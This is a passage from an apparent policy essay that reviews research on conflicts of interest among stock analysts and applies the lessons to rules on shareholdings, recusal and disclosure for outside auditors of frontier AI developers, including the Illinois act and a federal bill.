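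SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called the old restrictions "outdated and costly". In a statement carried by the financial news site Mondo Visione, he denied that the remaining protections were weaker and predicted that the change would expand research coverage. The evidence for that prediction is thin. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-06* (2025) cites a 2022 report in which SEC staff listed the settlement as one of several possible reasons for the decline in research on small companies but could not identify the cause. European rules requiring investors to pay separately for research may also have contributed.

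In the same notice, FINRA asked whether it should also loosen Rule 2241, including the ten-day wait. It argued that research budgets had shrunk and the business had changed while the rule's requirements had stayed much the same. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group for banks and brokers, replied in *Form Meets Function* (2025). Among other changes, it wants FINRA to stop making banks disclose when an analyst's pay depends on banking revenue, arguing that Rule 2241 already prohibits such pay. But the rule prohibits pay for specific deals and personal contributions to banking, not bonuses that rise with the bank's total revenue. Without the disclosure, readers might not learn about those bonuses.

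In February and June, FINRA (2026) planned to publish a notice on the research rules in the third quarter. By October, it was still gathering opinions and had filed no amendment with the SEC. It says only that it wants to streamline the rules "consistent with applicable statutes". Section 501 requires some period of silence after a share sale, as well as the disclosure the trade group wants to abolish. FINRA can therefore shorten the period of silence but probably cannot drop either requirement on its own.

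## Whether analysts' recommendations became less biased

After 2003, analysts at the banks that signed the Global Settlement became much less biased towards their banks' clients. It is less clear that the limits on pay caused this. Regulators also fined the banks and changed who supervised analysts and whom analysts could talk to, just as a long fall in share prices was ending.

### How researchers measure affiliation bias

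An analyst may give a bank's client a "buy" rating because it is a good company, so researchers test for bias by comparing analysts who cover the same companies at the same time. If affiliated analysts, whose banks have the company as a client, are consistently more favourable than unaffiliated ones, the difference is the affiliation bias.

Suppose analysts grade shares from 1 ("sell") to 5 ("strong buy"). These invented averages describe a group of companies that both kinds of analyst cover:

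| | Before a new rule | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated analysts | 4.5 | 3.8 | −0.7 |
| Unaffiliated analysts | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Affiliation bias | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Affiliated analysts lowered their ratings by 0.7 of a grade, but the rule can't account for the whole drop. Unaffiliated analysts, who had no client to please, lowered theirs by 0.4, perhaps because the economy was getting worse. Affiliation bias therefore fell by only the remaining 0.3.

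The method works only if no other change affected affiliated analysts alone. It also misses any bias that affiliated and unaffiliated analysts share. An analyst whose bank has never worked for a company may still flatter it in the hope of winning its next deal. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, also accounted for this pressure from potential clients, and found that analysts gave more favourable recommendations when their employers had larger conflicts.

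### Recommendations on newly listed companies

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 companies that first sold shares to the American public in 1990 and 1991. In the first year after listing, analysts at the lead underwriters, the banks in charge of the sales, issued 112 new "buy" ratings on these companies, while analysts at other firms issued 102. The sample contains only three "sell" ratings, none from a lead underwriter.

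The researchers then compared the recommended shares with those of companies of similar size:

| Average return relative to similar companies | Lead underwriter's "buy" | Other firms' "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from the rating | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Lead underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had recently fallen, perhaps to prop up the price. Investors seem to have partly discounted this advice, since these shares rose less on the news than shares recommended by other analysts, although that difference could be due to chance. But investors did not discount the advice enough. After a year, the shares that lead underwriters' analysts recommended had done 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by other analysts.

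Michaely and Womack tested whether these analysts were simply bad at their jobs. For each of 14 large underwriters, they compared recommendations on the bank's own clients with its recommendations on other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14, the recommendations on other banks' clients turned out better. If affiliation made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

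None of this proves that the analysts were dishonest. A company may choose the bank whose analyst already admires it most, so the enthusiasm may come before the fee. Or the analyst may grow attached to a company while helping to sell its shares. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether the bias came from honest enthusiasm or from a deliberate effort to please clients. All 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 investment bankers said it was deliberate. The bankers had no obvious reason to incriminate their own industry, but insiders would be likely to overlook unconscious bias.

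A later study by O'Brien and colleagues used the timing of downgrades to separate some of these explanations. *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations* (Carapeto and Gietzmann, 2004) reports that the study found affiliated analysts slower than others to downgrade a company after bad news and quicker to upgrade it after good news. A company has an honest reason to hire a bank whose analyst likes it, but its only reason to prefer an analyst who is slow to downgrade would be to keep bad news from investors. However, an analyst who sincerely believed in the company would also be slow to downgrade it, so the test does not prove intent.

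### The fall in "buy" ratings

*Securities Research* (2012), a Government Accountability Office review for Congress, covers ten studies of the reforms. Six examined how favourable analysts' ratings were, and five of those found fewer positive ratings after the reforms, more negative ones, or both.

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) found that analysts had 35 "buy" ratings outstanding for every "sell" at one point around 2000, and three for every "sell" by June 2003. The sample included 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokers, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*.

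However, the decline began in mid-2000, two years before NASD Rule 2711, the first detailed rule on analysts' conflicts. Technology shares had started to collapse that spring, and an honest analyst would have downgraded many of them. Barber and his colleagues' better evidence is that "buy" ratings fell faster at the settlement banks than elsewhere after the rule took effect. A bear market alone would not obviously explain the difference, although those banks may have covered more of the worst-hit companies.

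A less prominent part of the reforms made firms publish the mix of their ratings, and the same study found that this could help investors. "Buy" recommendations from the firms that gave the fewest outperformed those from the firms that gave the most by about half a percentage point a month, so an investor who checked the published mix could have told which "buy" ratings to take seriously. This disclosure is more useful than the one in the coin-jar experiment, where people learned that an adviser had a conflict but not how much she usually exaggerated.

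*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) came closer to measuring affiliation bias. From November 2000 to August 2002, analysts whose firms had recently underwritten a company's shares were more likely than others to rate it a "buy". That difference largely disappeared between September 2002 and December 2004, though affiliated analysts were still reluctant to publish unfavourable ratings. An earlier version of the paper, listed under Wang and Kadan, concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal".

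The timing helps to rule out two other explanations. Share prices hit bottom in October 2002 and rose strongly the next year, so analysts had good reason to be optimistic for most of the second period, yet favourable ratings became rarer. Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving selected analysts private information. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and Analysts Behavior* that this could have reduced bias in earnings forecasts, because analysts no longer had to flatter managers to get such information. But the regulation took effect in October 2000, before the first of Kadan's two periods began, which is too early to explain a change between them.

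New rating scales are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the change in measured bias. Kadan and his colleagues found that many firms switched from five grades to three after the reforms. Suppose an affiliated analyst had rated a company "strong buy" and an unaffiliated analyst had rated it "buy". On the new scale both would rate it "buy", and the measured bias would disappear even if neither changed her mind. The switch can also make analysts look more optimistic. The one study in GAO's review that found settlement banks becoming more optimistic counted how often analysts used their firm's highest grade. Merging "strong buy" with "buy" would make that grade more common even if no analyst's opinion changed.

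Many analysts also brought back the lost grade by naming a few shares as their "top picks". Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 top picks by 113 brokerage firms between 1999 and 2016. Top picks were more likely than ordinary "buy" recommendations to be investment banking clients, so a researcher who looked only at "buy", "hold" and "sell" could miss some of the remaining bias. But the top picks were also better investments on average than the ordinary "buys". Professional investors could tell the good top picks from the bad ones, but small investors could not.

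### Banks that paid penalties and banks that did not

The general rules applied to every bank, while the settlement eventually covered twelve. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller used this difference in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017) to test which of the two had affected analysts' bias.

Corwin and his colleagues subtracted the median rating of everyone covering a company from each analyst's rating of it, for every recommendation between 1998 and 2009. They then compared affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Most earlier studies counted a bank as affiliated only if it had sold a company's shares, but Corwin and his colleagues also included banks that had sold its bonds or advised it on mergers.

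Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were biased at both the twelve settlement banks and the other banks. Afterwards, the bias at the settlement banks fell by as much as 81 percent, and by the end of the period it had disappeared. Affiliated analysts at the other banks remained strongly biased, giving more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than their unaffiliated competitors. The switch to three grades did not explain the results.

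Corwin and colleagues conclude that the general rules were "largely ineffective" at the large banks outside the settlement. They think the twelve banks in the settlement changed their behaviour because the investigation and the penalties led them to expect biased research to cost them more.

The contrast is the best evidence in this literature that enforcement matters, but the settlement that fined the twelve banks also limited their analysts' pay and contact with bankers more tightly than the general rules did. Those stricter terms, rather than the harsher punishment, could have produced the result. The remaining restrictions ended in December 2025, so researchers may now be able to separate the two explanations. Bias should start to return at these banks if the terms were holding it down, but it may not if the banks changed because of the scandal.

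Regulators also watched the settlement banks more closely. GAO reports that each bank had to hire an independent monitor, and that FINRA examined the banks' compliance 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found problems in eight of those examinations. In one case, the barrier meant to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for almost nine months.

Across the industry, FINRA's routine examinations covering the research rules fell from 221 in 2005 to 65 in 2010. FINRA and SEC officials told GAO that the small number of enforcement cases showed the reforms were working, but it could also mean that there were too few examinations to catch violations. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA brought five cases over banking conflicts against firms outside the settlement. In three of them, bankers had influenced analysts' pay, which the rules had forbidden since 2002.

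At the settlement banks, the bias that remained after 2003 came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while those who joined later showed none. At the other banks, old and new analysts were both biased. Pay rules alone do not easily explain the difference between old and new analysts at the settlement banks, because both groups worked under the same rules. Corwin and his colleagues suggest that the settlement banks changed their culture, their training or the kind of people they hired. The older analysts may also have been reluctant to contradict what they had published for years, like the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment who had already advised their clients.

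Chen and Chen (2009) reached a more favourable verdict on Rule 2711. They used analysts' own earnings forecasts to estimate what shares should be worth, then checked whether the recommendations matched those estimates. The match was closer after the rule, and recommendations depended less on how much outside finance a company was raising or how much underwriting the analyst's bank did. They said that "Rule 2711 has enhanced analysts' independence" (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2010). But they studied sell-side analysts in general, so a large improvement at the twelve settlement banks could account for much of what they found.

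A comparison with Britain and Australia suggests that the American reforms had some effect beyond that of the worldwide market fall. When a bank advises a company on a merger, its analysts tend to be more favourable about that company than other analysts are. In the 180 days around a merger announcement, this extra optimism fell significantly more in the United States after the settlement than in the other two countries, where the settlement did not directly apply. The evidence for the 90 days before an announcement is mixed.

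Carapeto and Gietzmann found that the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts also narrowed in Britain. American banks dominated the London market and applied the new rules to their offices worldwide. A comparison with Britain may therefore understate what the reforms achieved.

### What happened when Congress relaxed the rules

The JOBS Act of April 2012 let analysts back into smaller companies' pitch meetings and allowed them to talk to potential investors before the shares were sold. Congress left the limits on analysts' pay in place, which makes the Act a useful test of whether pay rules are enough by themselves.

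*The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) studied companies that listed between 2004 and mid-2014. The new freedoms applied only to analysts at a company's underwriters, and only if the company had less than $1 billion in annual revenue. The researchers could therefore measure the gap between these analysts and unaffiliated analysts covering the same companies, then compare it with the gap at larger companies, where the rules had not changed. Their main sample had 506 companies covered by both kinds of analyst.

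After the Act, the affiliated analysts' first earnings forecasts became more optimistic and less accurate. Relative to unaffiliated analysts' errors, theirs grew more at small companies than at large ones, by 0.42 percent of the share price. For a $20 share, that difference is about 8 cents in a forecast of one quarter's earnings per share.

Investors partly discounted the new reports, since share prices reacted less to them than to earlier ones. But people who bought shares when the affiliated analysts began coverage lost 3 to 4 percent by the company's next earnings announcement.

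Bias therefore rose even though the pay rules stayed the same. Contact with bankers and managers may have made the analysts feel they were on the company's side, but money could still have played a part. Optimism encourages trading, which earns commissions for the bank and can raise an analyst's bonus. Dambra and his colleagues found that affiliated analysts' optimism was associated with more trading and higher offer prices after the Act than before it. Analysts who could speak to investors before the sale had more opportunity to turn optimism into revenue.

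The study's comparison group is small, since only 95 of the 506 companies were above the $1 billion limit. The researchers also couldn't see which analysts had attended meetings. Free Writings (2018), a blog on securities law, expresses doubt that anyone can easily tell how much analysts' involvement changed in practice. The settlement still kept some of the biggest banks' analysts out of pitch meetings, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of full involvement. The results also may not apply to older, better-known companies, which investors can learn about from other sources.

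### Whether investors got better advice

An analyst can become less biased without becoming more accurate. If an analyst who always forecasts earnings 5 cents too high starts forecasting 10 cents too high half the time and 10 cents too low the other half, she has no bias on average, but her forecasts are less accurate.

Analysts' recommendations may have become less biased after the reforms. In *Conflict-of-interest reforms and investment bank analysts' research biases*, Guan, Lu and Wong (2011) compared the years 1998 to 2001 with 2004 to 2007. They found that analysts at the settlement banks became less optimistic in their recommendations, relative to other analysts, but not in their earnings forecasts. They concluded that the reforms gave investors neither more profitable recommendations nor more accurate forecasts. According to GAO's summary, investment bank analysts' forecasts also became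 less accurate compared with those of other analysts.

Other studies in GAO's review had conflicting results. Three examined whether following analysts' recommendations became more profitable, and only one found that it did. Four examined how strongly share prices reacted to recommendations. One found a stronger reaction, and the others found a weaker or similar one.

Before the reforms, bias seems to have been expensive for investors who took the banks' advice literally. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, found that from 1996 to mid-2003, "buy" recommendations from independent firms beat those from investment banks by 0.031 percent a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year. GAO also cites evidence that biased research moved money from small investors to institutions, which knew not to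 trust it. Some economists reply that market prices were already adjusted for the bias.

*Conflict or Credibility* goes further and argues that conflicted research was good for the capital markets. A bank often knows good news about a client that securities law makes it risky to put in a prospectus. The bank could signal this news to investors by letting its analyst praise the company. This might work for an individual company that deserved the praise. But Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters' analysts had better information, and found that the shares these analysts recommended did worse than those recommended by other analysts.

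### What banks paid analysts for

The rules rested on the assumption that banks rewarded analysts for helping with deals, and the evidence supports this. In the 1990s, analysts who contributed to underwriting could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not, according to Michaely and Womack.

*What Drives Sell‐Side Analyst Compensation at High‐Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses confidential pay data from one major bank. Analysts earned more if they contributed to investment banking, covered more companies, appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of top stock pickers, or were voted onto an annual list of "All-Star" analysts by fund managers. The researchers found no sign that the bank paid more for accurate earnings forecasts. But accuracy was related to which analysts left the bank, so poor forecasting may have threatened an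 analyst's job more than her bonus.

In the All-Star vote, fund managers judge analysts on written reports and general service as well as forecasts. An analyst who returns calls promptly and arranges useful meetings can do well even if her forecasts are ordinary. The vote is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, which complicates any plan to replace banking bonuses with rewards for good research.

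In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm examined 16,625 sales of shares and bonds between December 1993 and June 2002 and found no evidence that aggressively optimistic recommendations made a bank more likely to win the underwriting work. Analysts could still have been under pressure. If every competing bank's analyst is enthusiastic, enthusiasm gives no bank an advantage, but a bank whose analyst said "sell" might still lose.

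Pay rules also don't cover the analyst's next job. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks, some of which might later hire them. An analyst's first earnings forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a possible future employer and her last was relatively pessimistic, which made it easier for that bank to beat expectations. She did not do this for banks that were unlikely to hire her. The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement, and the analysts whose forecasts favoured possible employers most were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. Auditors have a cooling-off period for some jobs of this kind, but the analyst pay rules did nothing to remove the incentive to favour a future employer.

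### Lower pay and the loss of star analysts

Analysts' pay fell sharply after the bubble. At one large bank, the median bonus dropped from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, adjusted for inflation, while the median salary stayed at roughly $175,000. Total pay fell from just over $1.1 million to about $648,000, according to the Rotman School of Management. The reforms were only part of the cause, because banks also had fewer deals to pay bonuses from.

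Star analysts, meaning those on the fund managers' annual list, were more likely to leave investment banks after the reforms. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Guan, Li and colleagues (2019) report that the share leaving rose from 5.1 percent before the reforms to 11.8 percent afterwards. Among those who left, the share going to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital firms rose from 24 percent to 31 percent.

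Lost bonuses are a plausible cause of star analysts' departures from the banks, although some may have left because they had also lost their influence over deals. Stars at firms with little or no investment banking did not become more likely to leave, as they should have if the rapid growth of hedge funds in these years explained the departures. Departures from the banks were also more common in industries that generated a lot of banking revenue, where analysts had lost the most. The researchers also allowed for the fall in the banks' own revenue.

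The departures seem to have made research less useful. Share prices moved more when the departed stars changed a forecast or recommendation than when their replacements did, so investors evidently valued the stars' opinions more. This does not show that the stars were less biased, however, since investors can also react strongly to a famous analyst who is wrong.

The study doesn't estimate what it would have cost to keep the analysts who left. The banks could have raised salaries or paid larger bonuses for accurate research, but they cut analysts' total pay by more than 40 percent. An AI company that took away its safety staff's shares without raising their other pay might also lose some of its best people.

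### Analysts who own the shares they cover

The rules let analysts own shares in companies they write about, so researchers can study how ownership relates to analysts' recommendations. The ban on auditors' holdings makes a similar study of auditors almost impossible. For *Analysts’ stock ownership and stock recommendations*, Chan, Lin and colleagues (2018) collected data on the holdings by hand from analysts' reports. According to Free Writings (2018), their data cover 74 firms from 2003 to 2012, when such holdings became much less common, possibly because more banks banned them.

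Analysts who owned a company's shares put more effort into covering it, and share prices reacted more to their recommendations. Their target prices, which predict where the share price will go, were more optimistic and less accurate than other analysts', but their earnings forecasts were neither. *Analyst Stock Ownership and Stock Recommendations*, a conference abstract on the same question, reports that owners' recommendations were also more optimistic.

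The difference between earnings forecasts and target prices makes sense if analysts worry about getting caught. A company publishes its earnings every quarter, and anyone can then see how far off the forecast was. A target price is usually for a year ahead, and an analyst who misses it can blame the market. Studies of affiliated analysts have similarly found more bias in recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than in forecasts of the next earnings figure. If reviewers with a stake are biased mainly about things nobody can check soon, a safety researcher's shares would matter least for a test result that a colleague can repeat and most for a judgement about rare or distant dangers.

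The benefits that Chan and his colleagues found may not come from owning shares. Analysts who owned shares tended to be more experienced, had better forecasting records before the study's comparison, and worked at smaller firms that had not underwritten the company's shares. An analyst may also buy shares in a company because she has studied it closely and likes it. Her effort and optimism would then have led to the purchase, rather than resulting from owning the shares. Investors could reasonably take her purchase as a sign that she believes her report. They could learn much less from shares that her employer had given her as pay, as AI companies do with their staff.

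Owning shares can also tempt analysts to sell while they advise others to buy. Chan and his colleagues found that 56 percent of the analysts who owned shares gave up their holding while they still rated the company a "buy". This suggests that many broke the rule that bars analysts from trading against their own recommendations. Some may have had permission to sell, for example because their bank had just banned such holdings, but their readers still saw a "buy" rating.

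## Financial-interest rules for outside AI evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI models are in much the same position as auditors, so lawmakers could apply the auditors' ownership ban to them with few changes. Illinois and the sponsors of a bill in Congress have written bans for evaluation firms, but they rely mostly on disclosure for the people who work there.

### What Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers of very large models whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. From January 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year to check that it has followed the act's main safety rules, such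 as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and keeping to it.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results. The act's list of definitions does not include "financial interest".

Suppose Anthropic hires an evaluation firm that owns no AI shares, but the firm's lead auditor used to work at Anthropic and still has $10 million of its shares. The ban applies to the "third party" that Anthropic hires, which is the firm. The audit report must separately name the people who worked on the audit and list any conflicts of interest. That list would be much less useful if everyone with a financial stake had to stay off the audit, so the most natural reading is that the lead auditor may keep her shares as long as the report discloses them.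 If Anthropic hired her directly, she would be the third party and the ban would apply to her.

A lawyer could argue for a stricter reading, in which the list of conflicts is meant for other problems, such as a friendship with an executive. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants use this phrase for professional standards that require independence, and their code bars audit team members from owning a client's shares. A court might decide that Illinois adopted that ban by using the phrase. But accountants wrote those standards for financial statements, and many AI evaluators are not accountants. The courts are unlikely to settle the question before the first audits in 2028.

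Disclosure alone may not help readers much. The act does not require the report to state the size of a holding, so $500 of shares could look the same as $10 million. In the coin-jar experiment, people discounted biased advice too little even when they knew exactly how the adviser was paid.

### The bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with similar rules on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by September except referral to two House committees. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported in November that the bill was unlikely to pass in this Congress. If it does not pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

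The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require yearly audits of developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Its ban on financial interests repeats the Illinois clause almost word for word, and the bill would also make the auditor list staff members' conflicts. But it replaces "auditing standards" with "auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which would make it harder to argue that the accountants' ban on individual shareholdings applies.

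The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need regular assessments by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules for these organisations. They would have to report their funding sources and check the independence of their own staff and leaders. Subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict rules. The department could ban individual shareholdings, allow small ones or require only disclosure.

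The licence also depends on independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", whereas the SEC's ownership ban mostly covers shares in the client. Ana, the auditor in the Chicago example, is allowed to own shares in the manufacturer's competitors. An evaluator who owned OpenAI shares while testing an Anthropic model might gain from a harsh report that delayed a rival. She might also gain from a lenient one, if a scandal at Anthropic would bring stricter rules for the whole industry. The industry-wide requirement could catch both conflicts.

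| | SEC ownership ban | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act: yearly audits | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Audit firm, audit team, its supervisors, partners in the lead partner's office, some consultants | Audit firm; staff disclose conflicts | Audit firm; staff disclose conflicts | Organisation, staff, leaders and subcontractors, under rules still to come |
| Indirect holdings | Only material ones break the rule; most diversified funds are fine | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left to the department |
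| Family | Spouse or live-in partner, and dependants | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left to the department |
| Threshold | Zero for direct holdings | None stated | None stated | Left to the department |
| Remedy | Firm loses its independence, and the client may need a new audit | Developer pays up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Developer pays up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | Assessor can lose its licence |

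Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is less than Anthropic spends on staff in an hour and a half. Under the federal bill, a developer that kept a conflicted auditor for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. Both penalties fall on the developer, although the auditor knows far more about its own staff's investments. Under the SEC's remedy, the audit firm can lose a client and the client can lose its audit, so both have a reason to check for conflicts.

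The federal bill would also protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury that resulted from the assessor's wilful misconduct. Economists who trust reviewers to stay honest usually cite fear of lawsuits as one reason. If Congress removes most of that fear, a strict rule on shares becomes more necessary.

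### Rules that evaluators have set for themselves

Several evaluators belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped write AEF-1. To comply with AEF-1's section on conflicts, SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results and does not let developers control its research. It sometimes asks a company to pay for an assessment, and its public reports state whether the company did. It also discloses other relevant conflicts.

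Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a clearer rule on shares. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it. This is probably stricter than the Illinois act, because disclosing the shares is not enough. Apollo also turns down investments and miscellaneous grants from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The norms leave open whether a spouse's shares or an index fund would count as a financial interest.

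Recusal lets a researcher keep her OpenAI shares and work on Anthropic's models instead. It works less well for the head of a small organisation, who hires the team, sets its priorities and decides which findings to publish. The SEC's ban avoids this problem by covering supervisors too.

METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but companies give it large amounts of free access to their models. A rule against financial interests would need to specify whether this access counts. The access is worth significant money to an evaluator, but its value does not rise when the company does well.

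Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would still fail the tests that accountants face. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accounting regulators take personal relationships seriously. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its audit partners had become too close to clients, one of them romantically. But a friendship does not automatically disqualify an auditor, and Gyges does not show that METR's friendships have changed its findings.

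METR's need for companies' cooperation has affected its reports in at least small ways. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that wanting to keep good working relationships had influenced which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important enough to include. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure without owning shares or taking fees.

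### Whether only the lead auditor should have to sell

Brundage and colleagues begin with the principle that individual auditors should have no direct stake in a company they assess, but they relax it because many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. Under their proposal, the lead auditor could not own shares directly and would have to disclose indirect interests. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them.

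The lead auditor may have less influence over the findings than this proposal assumes. If a biologist on the team decides that a model gives only harmless advice about viruses, a lead auditor with a background in computer security can do little to check her judgement. The biologist's $10 million in shares would then matter more than the lead auditor's. Under the SEC's rule, even Chloe, the junior auditor in Denver, would have to sell her $1,000 of shares before Ana's team consulted her.

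Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. Signing may make the lead auditor more careful, but it does not give him the biologist's knowledge.

A better compromise would apply the ban to anyone whose judgement the rest of the team cannot easily check. An engineer with shares could still set up the computers or run an automated test that a colleague could repeat. The biologist would have to sell her shares or stay off the audit. This fits the evidence on stock analysts, whose bias was greatest in target prices and other judgements that are hard to prove wrong.

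### Shares that their owner cannot sell

Shareholders can sell a listed company's shares in minutes. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had more trouble selling the OpenAI shares she kept after leaving the company. Barnes wrote that she eventually sold all of them to limit real or apparent conflicts with METR's work, and would have done so sooner if OpenAI had offered more chances to sell. In 2021, while she still worked there, she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of any OpenAI shares, but OpenAI did not allow her to donate them or give them to another employee.

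The pledge reduced Barnes's personal stake but did not remove the conflict, since she may have cared a lot about the charities that would receive the money. Private shares also give the company some power over the evaluator. OpenAI decided when Barnes could sell, so she had a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if she expected the share price to fall.

It is becoming easier for former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to sell their shares. Anthropic is now listed, and most of its former employees should be able to sell well before the Illinois audits start in 2028. OpenAI is still private, but its latest tender offer was open to former employees. A rule could require evaluators to sell their shares in a company at the first opportunity and stay off its audits until they have sold. The SEC already makes a similar allowance for auditors who inherit a client's shares.

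If an AI developer is listed on a stock market, an evaluator who tests its unreleased model may learn things that would move the share price, and insider trading law could then stop her from selling her shares. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators access like that of employees, according to the statement that Gyges quotes. An evaluator with that access might have secret information almost all the time, so she would need to sell before she started work, as the SEC requires of auditors who join a new client's audit.

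Selling can also bring forward a large tax bill. If an American evaluator had paid almost nothing for her $10 million of shares, she could owe about $2.4 million in federal capital gains tax, and often state tax too. She would owe tax eventually anyway, unless she gave the shares away or kept them until she died. The sale costs her little else, because she receives the market price. If she believes the shares will rise much further, selling will feel like a large loss, and that belief is one reason to keep her off the audit.

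### Index funds and shares in other companies

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, so most people with an American retirement account own a little of Alphabet. Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, so an evaluator can have a financial interest in a frontier developer without choosing to buy its shares.

Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing independence rules for these cases. The SEC's exception for diversified funds would work for most of them. Suppose an evaluator has $500,000 in an index fund that is 5 percent Alphabet. Her stake in Alphabet is worth $25,000, so a 5 percent fall in Alphabet's price would cost her $1,250. Someone with $10 million of Anthropic shares would lose $500,000 if their price fell by the same percentage.

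The Illinois act has no exception for diversified funds. If an evaluation firm keeps its reserves in an index fund that holds Google stock, a rival or an unhappy developer could argue that the firm has a financial interest in Google and therefore cannot audit it. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would disqualify nearly every firm with ordinary investments. Illinois could avoid the dispute by explicitly exempting diversified funds.

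The exemption should not cover a fund that invests only in AI companies, since a safety scandal at one developer could hurt all of them. Direct shares in Amazon or Alphabet are a harder case. Amazon's share price depends mostly on its own business, so a few thousand dollars of its shares would hardly tempt someone testing an Anthropic model, but several million dollars' worth could. For such shares, a limit based on the evaluator's wealth, like the 5 percent auditors have used for indirect interests, makes more sense than a ban.

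The family rule matters more. An evaluator might own nothing herself but be married to an Anthropic engineer with $10 million in shares. The SEC would treat those shares as the evaluator's own. Neither the Illinois act nor the federal bill mentions spouses, though an honest list of staff conflicts would have to include such a marriage. This could be a common problem, since evaluators and developers often live in the same city and know the same people.

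### Former employees of AI companies

Someone who has just left a frontier developer knows where its tests are weak and whom to ask about them, but if she evaluates that developer, she may have to judge her own work or her friends'. The SEC bars an auditor who used to work for a client from helping audit any period when she was employed there. If AI evaluators followed this rule, a researcher who left Anthropic in June 2026 could not help audit its safety practices for the first half of that year.

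Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, but not lead the audit. They also propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A register would help most with former employees, whose links to a company may not be obvious from a report that lists only names.

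A former employee who sells her shares may still have obligations to the company. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage it. OpenAI later told her by e-mail that it would release her from that promise. She did not think the fear of losing money had affected her decisions. In her experience, researchers held back criticism mainly because of confidentiality agreements, their wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the informal power of AI companies, which could, for example, become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for her former colleagues. An evaluator's list of conflicts should include any agreement of this kind, even if she owns no shares.

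### Whether there are enough people without a stake

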